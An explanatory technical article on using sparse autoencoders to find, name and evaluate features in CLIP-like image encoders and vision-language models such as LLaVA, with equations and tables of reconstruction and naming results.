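# Sparse features in image encoders and vision-language models: finding them, naming them, and testing what they explain

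## How does an image reach a language model, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many of these models chain three networks together. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small adapter converts these into vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer. Everything the language model receives about the image comes through the adapter as hundreds of vectors with thousands of numbers each, which no person can read.

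A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that expresses each such vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that individual directions will stand for things a person can name, such as stripes, a beach or a car crash. Researchers developed the method on text-only language models and then applied it to image encoders and vision-language models. They have not yet settled how much of the adapter's output these directions explain.

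### From the picture to the patch tokens

LLaVA is the usual example of this design because it is simple and its weights are public. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, with a single matrix as the adapter. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and raises the image resolution to 336×336 pixels.

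Suppose a user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate and asks which side the mug is on. The encoder, a vision transformer, divides the photograph into a 24×24 grid of 576 patches, each 14×14 pixels. It turns each patch into a patch token, a vector of 1,024 numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and adds one more vector, the CLS token, that belongs to no patch. Twenty-four layers then update all 577 vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Every position in the encoder can attend to every other, so the patch token for a piece of the plate's rim also holds some information about the rest of the picture.

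What the encoder writes into these vectors depends on its training. CLIP comes from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, who trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with their captions from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the two encoders and a linear projection after each produce N image vectors $I_i$ and N text vectors $T_j$, all of length one. The similarity of image i and caption j is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, I_i \cdot T_j$, where t is a learned scale. The loss is

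$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 real pairs, so each batch had about 1.07 billion possible pairings of an image with a caption.

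In the vision-transformer version of CLIP, $I_i$ comes from the CLS token alone, so training shapes the patch tokens only through what the CLS token takes from them by attention. *GalLoP* (2024) explains that the last layer's patch tokens are poor because the CLS token takes nothing from them after that layer, and earlier work recommends using those from the layer before. LLaVA-1.5 does this, discarding the CLS token and passing on the 576 patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. The CLS token becomes a good summary only in the late layers. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted simple classifiers to CLIP's vectors layer by layer, the CLS token did worse than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers and better in the final ones.

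The difference is large in cases like the mug and the plate. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) used test photographs that differ only in the relative position of two objects. CLIP matched captions to images 49.0% of the time on left versus right, against 50% for guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 96.6% using the same encoder with its weights unchanged. Li, Koh and Du then retrained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with a method that needs less compute. The version given all patch tokens scored 84.5%, and the version given only the CLS token scored 44.2%. Some of that drop may come from compressing the image into one vector instead of 576, however that vector was trained. Either way, an SAE fitted to CLS tokens is weak evidence about what LLaVA's adapter receives.

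### Through the adapter and into the language model

The adapter of LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch token $v_i$ and computes

$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2$$

where GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. In the version with a language model of 7 billion parameters, $W_1$ takes 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and $W_2$ keeps 4,096, so the adapter has about 21 million parameters. It works on each patch token separately, and 576 patch tokens become 576 visual tokens.

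Other models vary this scheme. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists linear and attention-based adapters as well as two-layer ones. InternVL3.5 merges every 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, leaving 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, encodes up to five views of the same image, which produces up to 2,880 visual tokens according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

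LLaVA's training has two stages, and the encoder stays frozen in both. The first stage uses several hundred thousand captioned images to train only the adapter, which learns to produce visual tokens that lead the language model to predict the right caption. The second stage trains the adapter and the language model together on questions and answers about images.

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 captioned images provide most of the benefit of the first stage. They also averaged the weights of two adapters that had started from the same random weights but trained on different image collections, and the result worked at least as well as either adapter. When the two adapters had started from different random weights, a standard caption score fell from about 80 to 0.7 at the midpoint between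 them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that this stage does a coarse alignment, moving visual vectors into a region that the language model can handle, and that many different adapters do this equally well. If so, the exact direction in which an adapter represents "mug" is partly an accident of its training, and a dictionary fitted to one adapter's output may not work on another's.

The language model now receives one sequence, the visual tokens followed by the vectors for the words of the question. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update at position i and layer l as

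$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

with $a$ for the output of attention and $f$ for that of the feed-forward network. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 repeats this through 32 layers. Attention here runs only backwards, from later positions to earlier ones. A visual token therefore never depends on a question that comes after it, while the words of the question can draw on the whole image. At the last position of the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary. The model outputs one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

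Neo and colleagues also tested where in the sequence LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object. They picked images with one small instance of the object and replaced the visual tokens at its location and immediately around it, about 33 of 576, with an average vector. The model then stopped naming the object in 72% of the cases where it had originally described it. This figure was only 5% when they instead replaced the few visual tokens with unusually large norms, which earlier work suspected of storing a summary of the whole scene. So the visual tokens roughly preserve where things are in the picture. It is harder to find out what each token represents. When Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the language model's own word vectors, they found a fitting word for 34 to 62% of the tokens with one family of language models and for fewer than 20% with another.

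### Why not read the numbers one at a time?

The simplest way to interpret one number in the vector is to look at the images on which it is highest, but those images often have nothing obvious in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit in CLIP that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

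The common explanation rests on two ideas. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. The strength of a concept is how far the vector extends along its direction, and concepts that occur together add up. A vector $x$ is then $x \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$, where $b$ is a constant offset, $d_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, and most of the strengths $a_k$ are zero. The hypothesis may fail for some concepts, such as hue, which runs in a circle and so can't be captured by a single direction.

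The other idea is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few of them occur at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, showed this in networks small enough to understand completely. One network was trained to compress five quantities into two dimensions and recover them by $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so one active quantity adds a small error to each of its two neighbours, which a slightly negative $b$ and the ReLU remove. If two quantities are active at once, these errors add up and show in the output,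 but this seldom happens when the quantities are rare. Each of the two dimensions responds to several of the five quantities, so each is polysemantic when inspected on its own.

Superposition is not the only possible explanation for polysemantic units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which they arise from noise or from the training penalty, even when there are enough dimensions. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own evidence. He now thinks a famous neuron in an early image classifier, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. He also estimates that nearly 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected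 that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported.

Even if Cammarata is right, we still need another method for the vectors between the image and the answer. A neuron in Cammarata's sense has a non-linear function that acts on it alone, which is a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. No such function acts on the individual numbers in a residual stream or an adapter's output. If we rotated the language model's whole residual stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the numbers would change but the answers would be exactly the same. Directions in these spaces can be meaningful, but we have no special reason to expect the coordinate axes to be.

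### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE learns a set of directions from examples, without labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the basic form on patch tokens:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

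The SAE's encoder, which is separate from the image encoder, compares the vector x with every entry of the dictionary and outputs one activation per entry, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that entry's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A feature is one dictionary entry together with its activation and decoder direction. The first term of the loss measures how far $\hat{x}$ is from x. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all activations times a constant λ, and it pushes activations towards zero.

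The dictionary is larger than the vector, and the ratio of the two sizes is the expansion factor. Stevens and colleagues trained 24,576 features on vectors of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 32. Two further numbers describe the result. L0 is the count of non-zero activations for a vector, usually given as an average. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

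where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. An SAE that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1, and a perfect one has 0. Some papers report $R^2$, which is 1 − FVU.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length one should have the activation c. The loss $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, so the activation comes out λ/2 too small, or zero if c is below λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the K largest activations and setting the others to zero. But then an empty patch of sky gets as many features as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors, K per vector on average, so that complicated vectors can use more features than simple ones.

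Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the reconstruction term instead. They add up the errors of several reconstructions, the first using only the first block of features, the next using a larger block that contains it, and so on up to the full dictionary. With the default block sizes used by Pach and colleagues, a dictionary of 65,536 features has to reconstruct the vector from its first 4,096 features, from its first 12,288, from its first 28,672, and from all of them. Because the early features must be useful without the later ones, they tend to capture general concepts, while the later ones capture details. In their experiments, this lowered $R^2$ by two or three percentage points.

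All variants trade sparsity against accuracy. In Matryoshka SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's final image vector, $R^2$ was 31.3% with one active feature per vector (FVU 0.69), 66.8% with 20 (0.33) and 74.9% with 50 (0.25). They chose 20, which leaves a third of the variance outside the dictionary. FVU also counts all variance equally, whether or not later parts of the model depend on it. A low-variance direction can distinguish "left" from "right", and a few unusually long vectors can dominate the total. Stevens and colleagues scale all vectors to the same length before training, which solves only the second of these problems.

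### What sparsity rewards

In two dimensions, we can check by hand what the loss does. Suppose the dictionary contains three directions, or atoms, each of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector to rebuild is (3, 4).

The first two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct (3, 4) exactly with activations 3 and 4. The third, (0.6, 0.8), does so alone with an activation of 5. Both reconstructions have zero error, so only sparsity distinguishes them. The first solution has an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 7λ, and the second has an L0 of 1 and a penalty of 5λ. A TopK SAE with K = 1 also favors the third atom, because it leaves no error, while (1, 0) alone leaves a squared error of 16 and (0, 1) alone leaves 9. The encoder must do more than measure how far the vector extends along each atom. If it did only that, it would output 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would combine these into (6,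 8), twice the correct vector.

Suppose the first coordinate records how red something is and the second how round it is. If the training images contain many tomatoes, all near the ratio 3 to 4, the third atom reduces the activations needed to represent each one, and "tomato" is a fair name for it. Now suppose the coordinates instead record a studio background and a photo agency's watermark, which happen to occur together. With the same numbers, the SAE learns the same atom, even though no person would count it as one concept, because the loss depends only on errors and activations and not on whether an atom is meaningful.

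The L1 penalty also distorts how the separate atoms activate. The vector (3, 1) represents something very red and slightly round. Activations of 3 on "red" and 1 on "round" reconstruct it exactly, with an L1 norm of 4. Activations of 2.25 on "red" and 1.25 on the tomato atom also reconstruct it exactly, but with an L1 norm of 3.5. The penalty favors the second version, so the "round" feature stays at zero on an object that is somewhat round. Someone who named that feature "round" after the images that activate it most strongly will find exceptions that the images alone can't explain.

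### Three places for a dictionary

One can fit an SAE at three points along the image's path, and the results answer different questions.

An SAE applied to the image encoder shows which properties of images the encoder separates, before any language model is involved. For example, Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Brazilian scenes and symbols. Such a feature may still not affect the answer, because the adapter can shrink its direction to almost nothing or the language model may not use it.

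An SAE at the adapter's output works on the visual tokens that the language model receives. The adapter processes each patch token separately, so a visual token contains no information that its patch token lacked, but the adapter does change the geometry. In the first LLaVA, the adapter is a single matrix, so the visual tokens lie in a flat subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions and each direction in the encoder's output still maps to a single direction. The two-layer adapter bends that subspace, so one encoder feature can become several.

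In the language model's layers, visual tokens share the residual stream with words, and they can be decomposed with either a multimodal dictionary or a text dictionary. A multimodal dictionary is trained on images and text, so it can adapt to whatever the visual tokens contain, and a low FVU shows little more than that they can be written as sparse sums. A text dictionary is trained on text alone, so if it reconstructs visual tokens well, they consist largely of directions that the language model already uses for words. This test is clearest when the language model stays frozen while the adapter is trained, because any text feature that then responds to an image existed before the model received images. A high FVU from a text dictionary is harder to interpret, because the unexplained part may be useless to the language model or may be visual information that the model uses but did not need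 for text.

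## What do sparse dictionaries find inside CLIP and other image encoders?

CLIP's text encoder places words in the same space as images, so one can decompose an image vector without learning any directions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this by encoding a long list of words and finding a sum of a few word vectors that comes close to the image vector. An SAE instead learns the directions first, and researchers name them afterward.

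### Words as the dictionary

SpLiCE's dictionary holds the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public image dataset. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates and phrases whose vector is almost the average of the vectors for their two words.

Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, which researchers call the modality gap. To bring them together, the method subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescales everything to length one. Write z for the resulting image vector and C for the matrix whose columns are the word vectors. The task is to find the fewest words that come close enough:

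$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(z, Cw) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The weights w can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Searching through all combinations of 15,000 words would take far too long, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem that replaces the count with an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that each image gets between 5 and 20 words. The words often fit well, and they can expose oddities in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman". The team looked through the 600 pictures in that class and found at least 70 of women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

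The method depends on CLIP's vectors adding up as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two pictures onto one blank canvas and tested whether a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors gives the vector of the combined picture. The best weights were close to one half each, which they take as preliminary support. But the cosine between the sum and the combined picture's vector was only about 0.76, so about 42% of that vector's squared length lies outside the sum's direction.

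In zero-shot classification, CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest text vector. SpLiCE's reconstructions did nearly as well at this as the original image vectors, but they were often no closer to those vectors than reconstructions from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing information is not semantic, and give camera orientation and lighting as examples. Zero-shot classification can't settle this, because it only compares image vectors with text vectors, so it isn't affected by anything in an image vector that lies outside the directions of words. Lighting can also matter to users of a vision-language model, who may well ask where the light in a photograph comes from.

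SpLiCE also misses things with long names. Many ImageNet classes are animals that no one- or two-word phrase describes well, such as the red-breasted merganser. Accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary.

An SAE has no such limit, since it can learn a direction for any pattern that recurs in its training data, but the directions come without names and depend partly on the training run. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs on the same vectors from SigLIP2, an encoder similar to CLIP, changing only the random seed. For every two dictionaries, they paired the 4,096 features in one with those in the other as closely as possible, then averaged the cosines between paired directions. The average was 0.16, where identical dictionaries would score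 1. For the 512 most heavily used features of each run, which account for about 99% of all activation, it was 0.92. So common features, such as "red" or "two women", come back in every run, while rare ones like "yaks" can be coherent and still be missing from another run's dictionary.

### Low error, few names

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports some of the lowest reconstruction errors for CLIP. It studies the final image vector of ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP's vision transformer, which splits images into patches 14 pixels wide. This vector has 768 numbers, and the paper's smallest dictionary has 6,144 features.

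Their SAE is also a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests the number of active features instead of blocks of the dictionary. Each reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary and keeps more active features than the one before:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ largest activations. The smallest k is 64, and k then doubles until it reaches the size of the dictionary. The 64 strongest features are always among the 128 strongest, and so on, so training favors solutions in which the strongest activations capture the main content of the image and weaker ones add detail. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small k. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the limit and keep every positive activation.

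With larger weights for small k, 83% of activations are zero, the cosine between original and reconstruction is 0.997, and the FVU is 0.007 on ImageNet pictures and 0.060 on captions. The low FVU is weak evidence that the vector is a sum of a few concepts, because about 1,050 of the 6,144 features are active and the vector has only 768 numbers. Any 768 independent directions can express any such vector exactly if the weights are free. With only 50 active features, the SAEs of Pach and colleagues from the previous section missed a quarter of the variance.

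The same caution applies to a striking result from Zaigrajew and colleagues. An SAE they trained only on CLIP's caption vectors reconstructed image vectors with an FVU of 0.015, using about 1,200 features per image.

Zaigrajew and colleagues then tried to name the features by comparing each decoder direction with CLIP's text vectors for a list of common words. A feature received a name if its cosine with the best-matching word exceeded 0.42 and was more than twice its cosine with the second-best word, and if no other feature matched the word better. Of the 6,144 features, 140 passed. Larger dictionaries produced fewer named features, with 132 of 12,288 and 121 of 24,576. The table compares several of their SAEs with 6,144 features.

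| SAE | FVU on ImageNet | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 64 | 0.172 | 238 |
| TopK, K = 256 | 0.011 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 0.007 | 140 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.002 | 125 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 0.004 | 29 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | 0.002 | 8 |

The naming test partly explains why so few features get names despite the low FVU. The word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a feature that responds perfectly to blue will have a similar cosine with all three, so it fails the second condition even though its meaning is clear. Without that condition, 237 features of the first Matryoshka SAE pass instead of 140. A feature whose meaning takes a phrase to describe fails either way. So 140 is a lower bound, probably a loose one, on the number of features a person could make sense of.

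But apart from the Matryoshka SAEs, the dictionaries in the table with lower error have fewer nameable features. An SAE can reconstruct a vector very well by spreading it over many weak activations, without any single direction having to represent much. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak activations to reconstruction rather than meaning. Nested training helps, yielding 125 named features at an FVU of 0.002, compared with 8 for the L1 penalty.

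More recent work supports the view that how well an SAE reconstructs its input is separate from how meaningful its features are. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on patch tokens from three image encoders. They scored each feature by how well a language model could predict its activations from a short description, and validated this score with a user study. The standard SAE measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between directions, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

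We would want to know how much of the image vector the named features account for together, but neither the FVU nor the number of names measures this. A hundred named features could cover much of a typical image if they fire often and strongly, but would cover almost nothing if they fire rarely.

### Features for pictures and features for captions

Naming a feature by its closest word assumes that CLIP represents a concept in the same direction whether it comes from a picture or a caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues examined this in four joint spaces for images and text. These were CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which resemble CLIP but use a different training loss, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting images and text piece by piece. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 vectors from captioned photographs, with images and captions sharing one dictionary. For each feature i they computed a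 modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[f_i]}$$

A feature that fires equally on pictures and captions scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the heavily used features were even more one-sided. The dictionary therefore has mostly separate features for pictures and captions, although the space is meant to bring the two together.

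The Bridge Score measures how the two sets connect. For feature i on the image side and feature j on the caption side, with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ of length one, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\, f_j(y)\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the average runs over matching pairs of an image vector x and a caption vector y. The first factor is large if the two features tend to be active on the two halves of the same pair, and the second if their directions are similar. A picture feature for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a whole cluster of caption features about surfing.

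A line of algebra shows why such pairs are enough. The reconstructions are $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$ and $\hat{y} = \sum_j f_j(y)\,d_j$, so their dot product is $\sum_{ij} f_i(x) f_j(y)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$. Averaged over matching pictures and captions, this dot product is the sum of all Bridge Scores, so each score is one feature pair's contribution to the similarity between pictures and their captions. CLIP's training loss depends only on such similarities. It requires directions on one side to point roughly the same way as the corresponding directions on the other, but it doesn't require any feature to be active on both sides. However, two features that are active on nearly every photograph and nearly every caption will also score high, even though they don't help tell the right caption from a wrong one.

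Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the SAE's separation of images and captions to the way it selects features. They used each feature's direction as a simple classifier for telling images from captions. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing, even though the features fired almost only on images or almost only on captions. If a feature's values are slightly higher for images than for captions, it can pass BatchTopK's cutoff for images and miss it for captions, even when its direction has little to do with the difference between them.

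Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a more basic reason in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then looked for features active on the same image-caption pairs. The two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. For "policeman" the cosine was 0.50. Closely matched features pointed in clearly different directions in all four models they tested. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because two directions can both be useless for telling images from captions and still differ from each other.

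If a concept has different directions for images and captions, using one feature for both causes error. Suppose the concept has strength z, and the two directions have a cosine of ρ. The best single direction lies halfway between them, and Lee and colleagues show that using it leaves an error of $\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$ for images and the same for captions. For baseball, that is 21% of the concept's squared strength. Two separate features leave no error, so an SAE with room for both will learn both.

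This probably also shortened the list of names that Zaigrajew and colleagues obtained, because their test requires a cosine above 0.42 between a direction learned from images and a text vector. If the two studies' numbers are roughly comparable, even a correct match like the one for "policeman" would pass only narrowly.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, attribute more of the split to the training loss. They prove that if a fully split dictionary exists for a set of matching pairs, there is also a dictionary in which the two halves of every pair share active features. However, the new dictionary may need one extra entry for every pair in the data, so the shared features may represent individual pairs rather than concepts. They propose adding a penalty to the SAE's loss, $\sum_i \sqrt{f_i(x)^2 + f_i(y)^2}$ for each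 matching pair. If a picture and its caption each activate one feature with strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the features are different and 1.41 when they are the same. Together with a form of random masking, this penalty produced more features that respond to both images and text.

Lee and colleagues compared this penalty with their own method of training separate SAEs and pairing their features afterwards. On photographs with captions, the mean squared error was 0.090 for an ordinary shared SAE, 0.105 for the SAE with the penalty, and 0.089 for the separate SAEs. Using only the sparse activations, the paired SAEs ranked a correct caption first for 16.0% of the images, against 7.1% with the penalty. The SAE with the penalty did slightly better on ImageNet classification, at 26.6% against 25.1%. If the split reflects how CLIP's embedding space is arranged, and is not just an artifact of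 SAEs, we would expect the penalty to increase the error, as it did here.

### Patch tokens and the scope of a feature

Most of these results concern a single vector for the whole image, which LLaVA's adapter never receives. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) instead trained SAEs on patch tokens, including those from CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. They took the tokens from the last layer, whereas LLaVA-1.5 takes them from the second-to-last layer.

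A patch-token feature that fires on dogs may respond to fur within one patch, or it may use evidence from the whole animal and its surroundings. Ro and colleagues call the extent of this evidence the feature's information scope and measure it by shifting the picture slightly. They enlarge an image to 25×25 patches and cut out two crops of 24×24, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 23×23 patches with identical pixels and differ only in the position of those patches and in a thin strip at the edge.

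They then map where a feature is active in the shared area of each crop, and compute how far, on average, one would have to move the activation in one map to turn it into the other. Dividing by the diagonal of the shared area and averaging over the five images that activate the feature most gives the Contextual Dependency Score:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

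Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two maps for image m, each rescaled to sum to one. EMD (earth mover's distance) is the average distance the activation moves between them, and D is the diagonal, about 32.5 patches. One local feature that Ro and colleagues show has a score of 0.017, so its activation moves by about half a patch. One global feature has a score of 0.32 and moves by more than ten patches, although the pixels are the same. Most features form a clear peak at low scores, and a smaller number lie well above it. With the cutoff at 0.13, this encoder's dictionary has 22,323 local and 10,445 global features.

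The global features are closely tied to outlier tokens, the few patch tokens with unusually large norms. Earlier research found that these tokens tend to appear in uninformative areas such as plain background, and that they hold little information about their own patch but summarize the whole image well. The encoder seems to reuse these positions to store information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues add that shifting the crop by one patch often makes the outliers appear somewhere else. In the version of ViT-L/14 with smaller input images, global features had an average total activation of 172 on outlier tokens and 3 on ordinary ones, while local features had 25 and 52. At 336 pixels the separation is less clean, because local features are also more active on outlier tokens than on ordinary ones.

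Because an unstable position doesn't prove that a feature describes the whole image, Ro and colleagues also tested which tasks each group of features is useful for. They subtracted one group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained simple linear models on what remained. For LLaVA's encoder, removing the local features lowered the score for dividing a scene into labelled regions from 24.9 to 15.5, while removing the global ones lowered it only to 24.0. The pattern was much the same for SigLIP2 and for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. When the task was to classify the main object, accuracy with LLaVA's encoder rose from 80.7% to 82.9% without the local features and to 82.1% without the global ones, so either group seems to be enough for that task.

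The method complicates this because subtracting a group's contribution leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the token. The linear model's performance without the local features therefore comes from both the global features and whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Local features probably matter more to a vision-language model, since LLaVA-1.5 could usually still name an object after Neo and colleagues replaced the model's high-norm visual tokens. A dictionary for such an encoder is also likely to contain a sizeable minority of features whose position in the image is a poor guide to what they represent.

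### How much of the patch tokens the dictionaries reconstruct

Ro and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on several encoders. Each SAE had a dictionary 32 times as large as the vector and averaged 30 active features per token. They measured the results on ImageNet's validation images. B, L and G stand for base, large and giant models.

| Encoder | FVU, all tokens | FVU, outlier tokens | Average cosine, all tokens |
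|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.913 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.925 |
| SigLIP2-G | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.918 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.912 |

Thirty active features are far fewer than the 768 or more numbers in each token, so these figures are much stronger evidence of sparse structure than an FVU of 0.007 with a thousand active features. The dictionary for LLaVA's encoder leaves 11.5% of the variance unexplained.

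The FVU probably understates the reconstruction error for most patches. Outlier tokens have such large norms that they supply a disproportionate share of the total variance, and the SAEs reconstruct them almost perfectly, which lowers the FVU over all tokens. The average cosine between vectors and their reconstructions weights every token equally and looks less favorable. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.911, the average for DINOv2-B, misses at least 17% of the original vector's squared length, yet that encoder's FVU is only 0.039. The same calculation gives about 17% for LLaVA's encoder. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between encoders, since SigLIP2-B's FVU is less than a third of CLIP-B/16's while their cosines are fairly close.

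ImageNet also makes the test easier, because the SAEs were trained on images from the same collection and most of these images show one main object. A screenshot or a photo of a crowded street may be harder to reconstruct with 30 features.

### Sparsity from the start

All these methods look for sparse structure in a finished encoder. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained a CLIP model whose final vectors are sparse. They added a ReLU after the last projection and made the projection 72 times as wide, so the final vector has 55,296 entries instead of 768.

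No part of this set-up directly enforces sparsity, but the ReLU and the wider projection together produce it. CLIP's loss lowers the similarity between an image and the wrong captions. When no entry can be negative, the dot product of two vectors is zero only if they have no active entry in common, so unrelated images and captions come to use different entries. This requires many entries, which is why the width matters. In small trial runs, the ReLU alone made the model less accurate, and widening the projection made up for the drop. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and a TopK rule. Both made the vectors sparse from the first steps of training and gave less accurate models than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

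They then trained full-sized models on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs. The two sparse versions cap the scale factor t in CLIP's loss at different values, and a lower cap gives sparser vectors.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries | all 768 | 0.66% (about 365) | 0.47% (about 260) |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
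| Right image found for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
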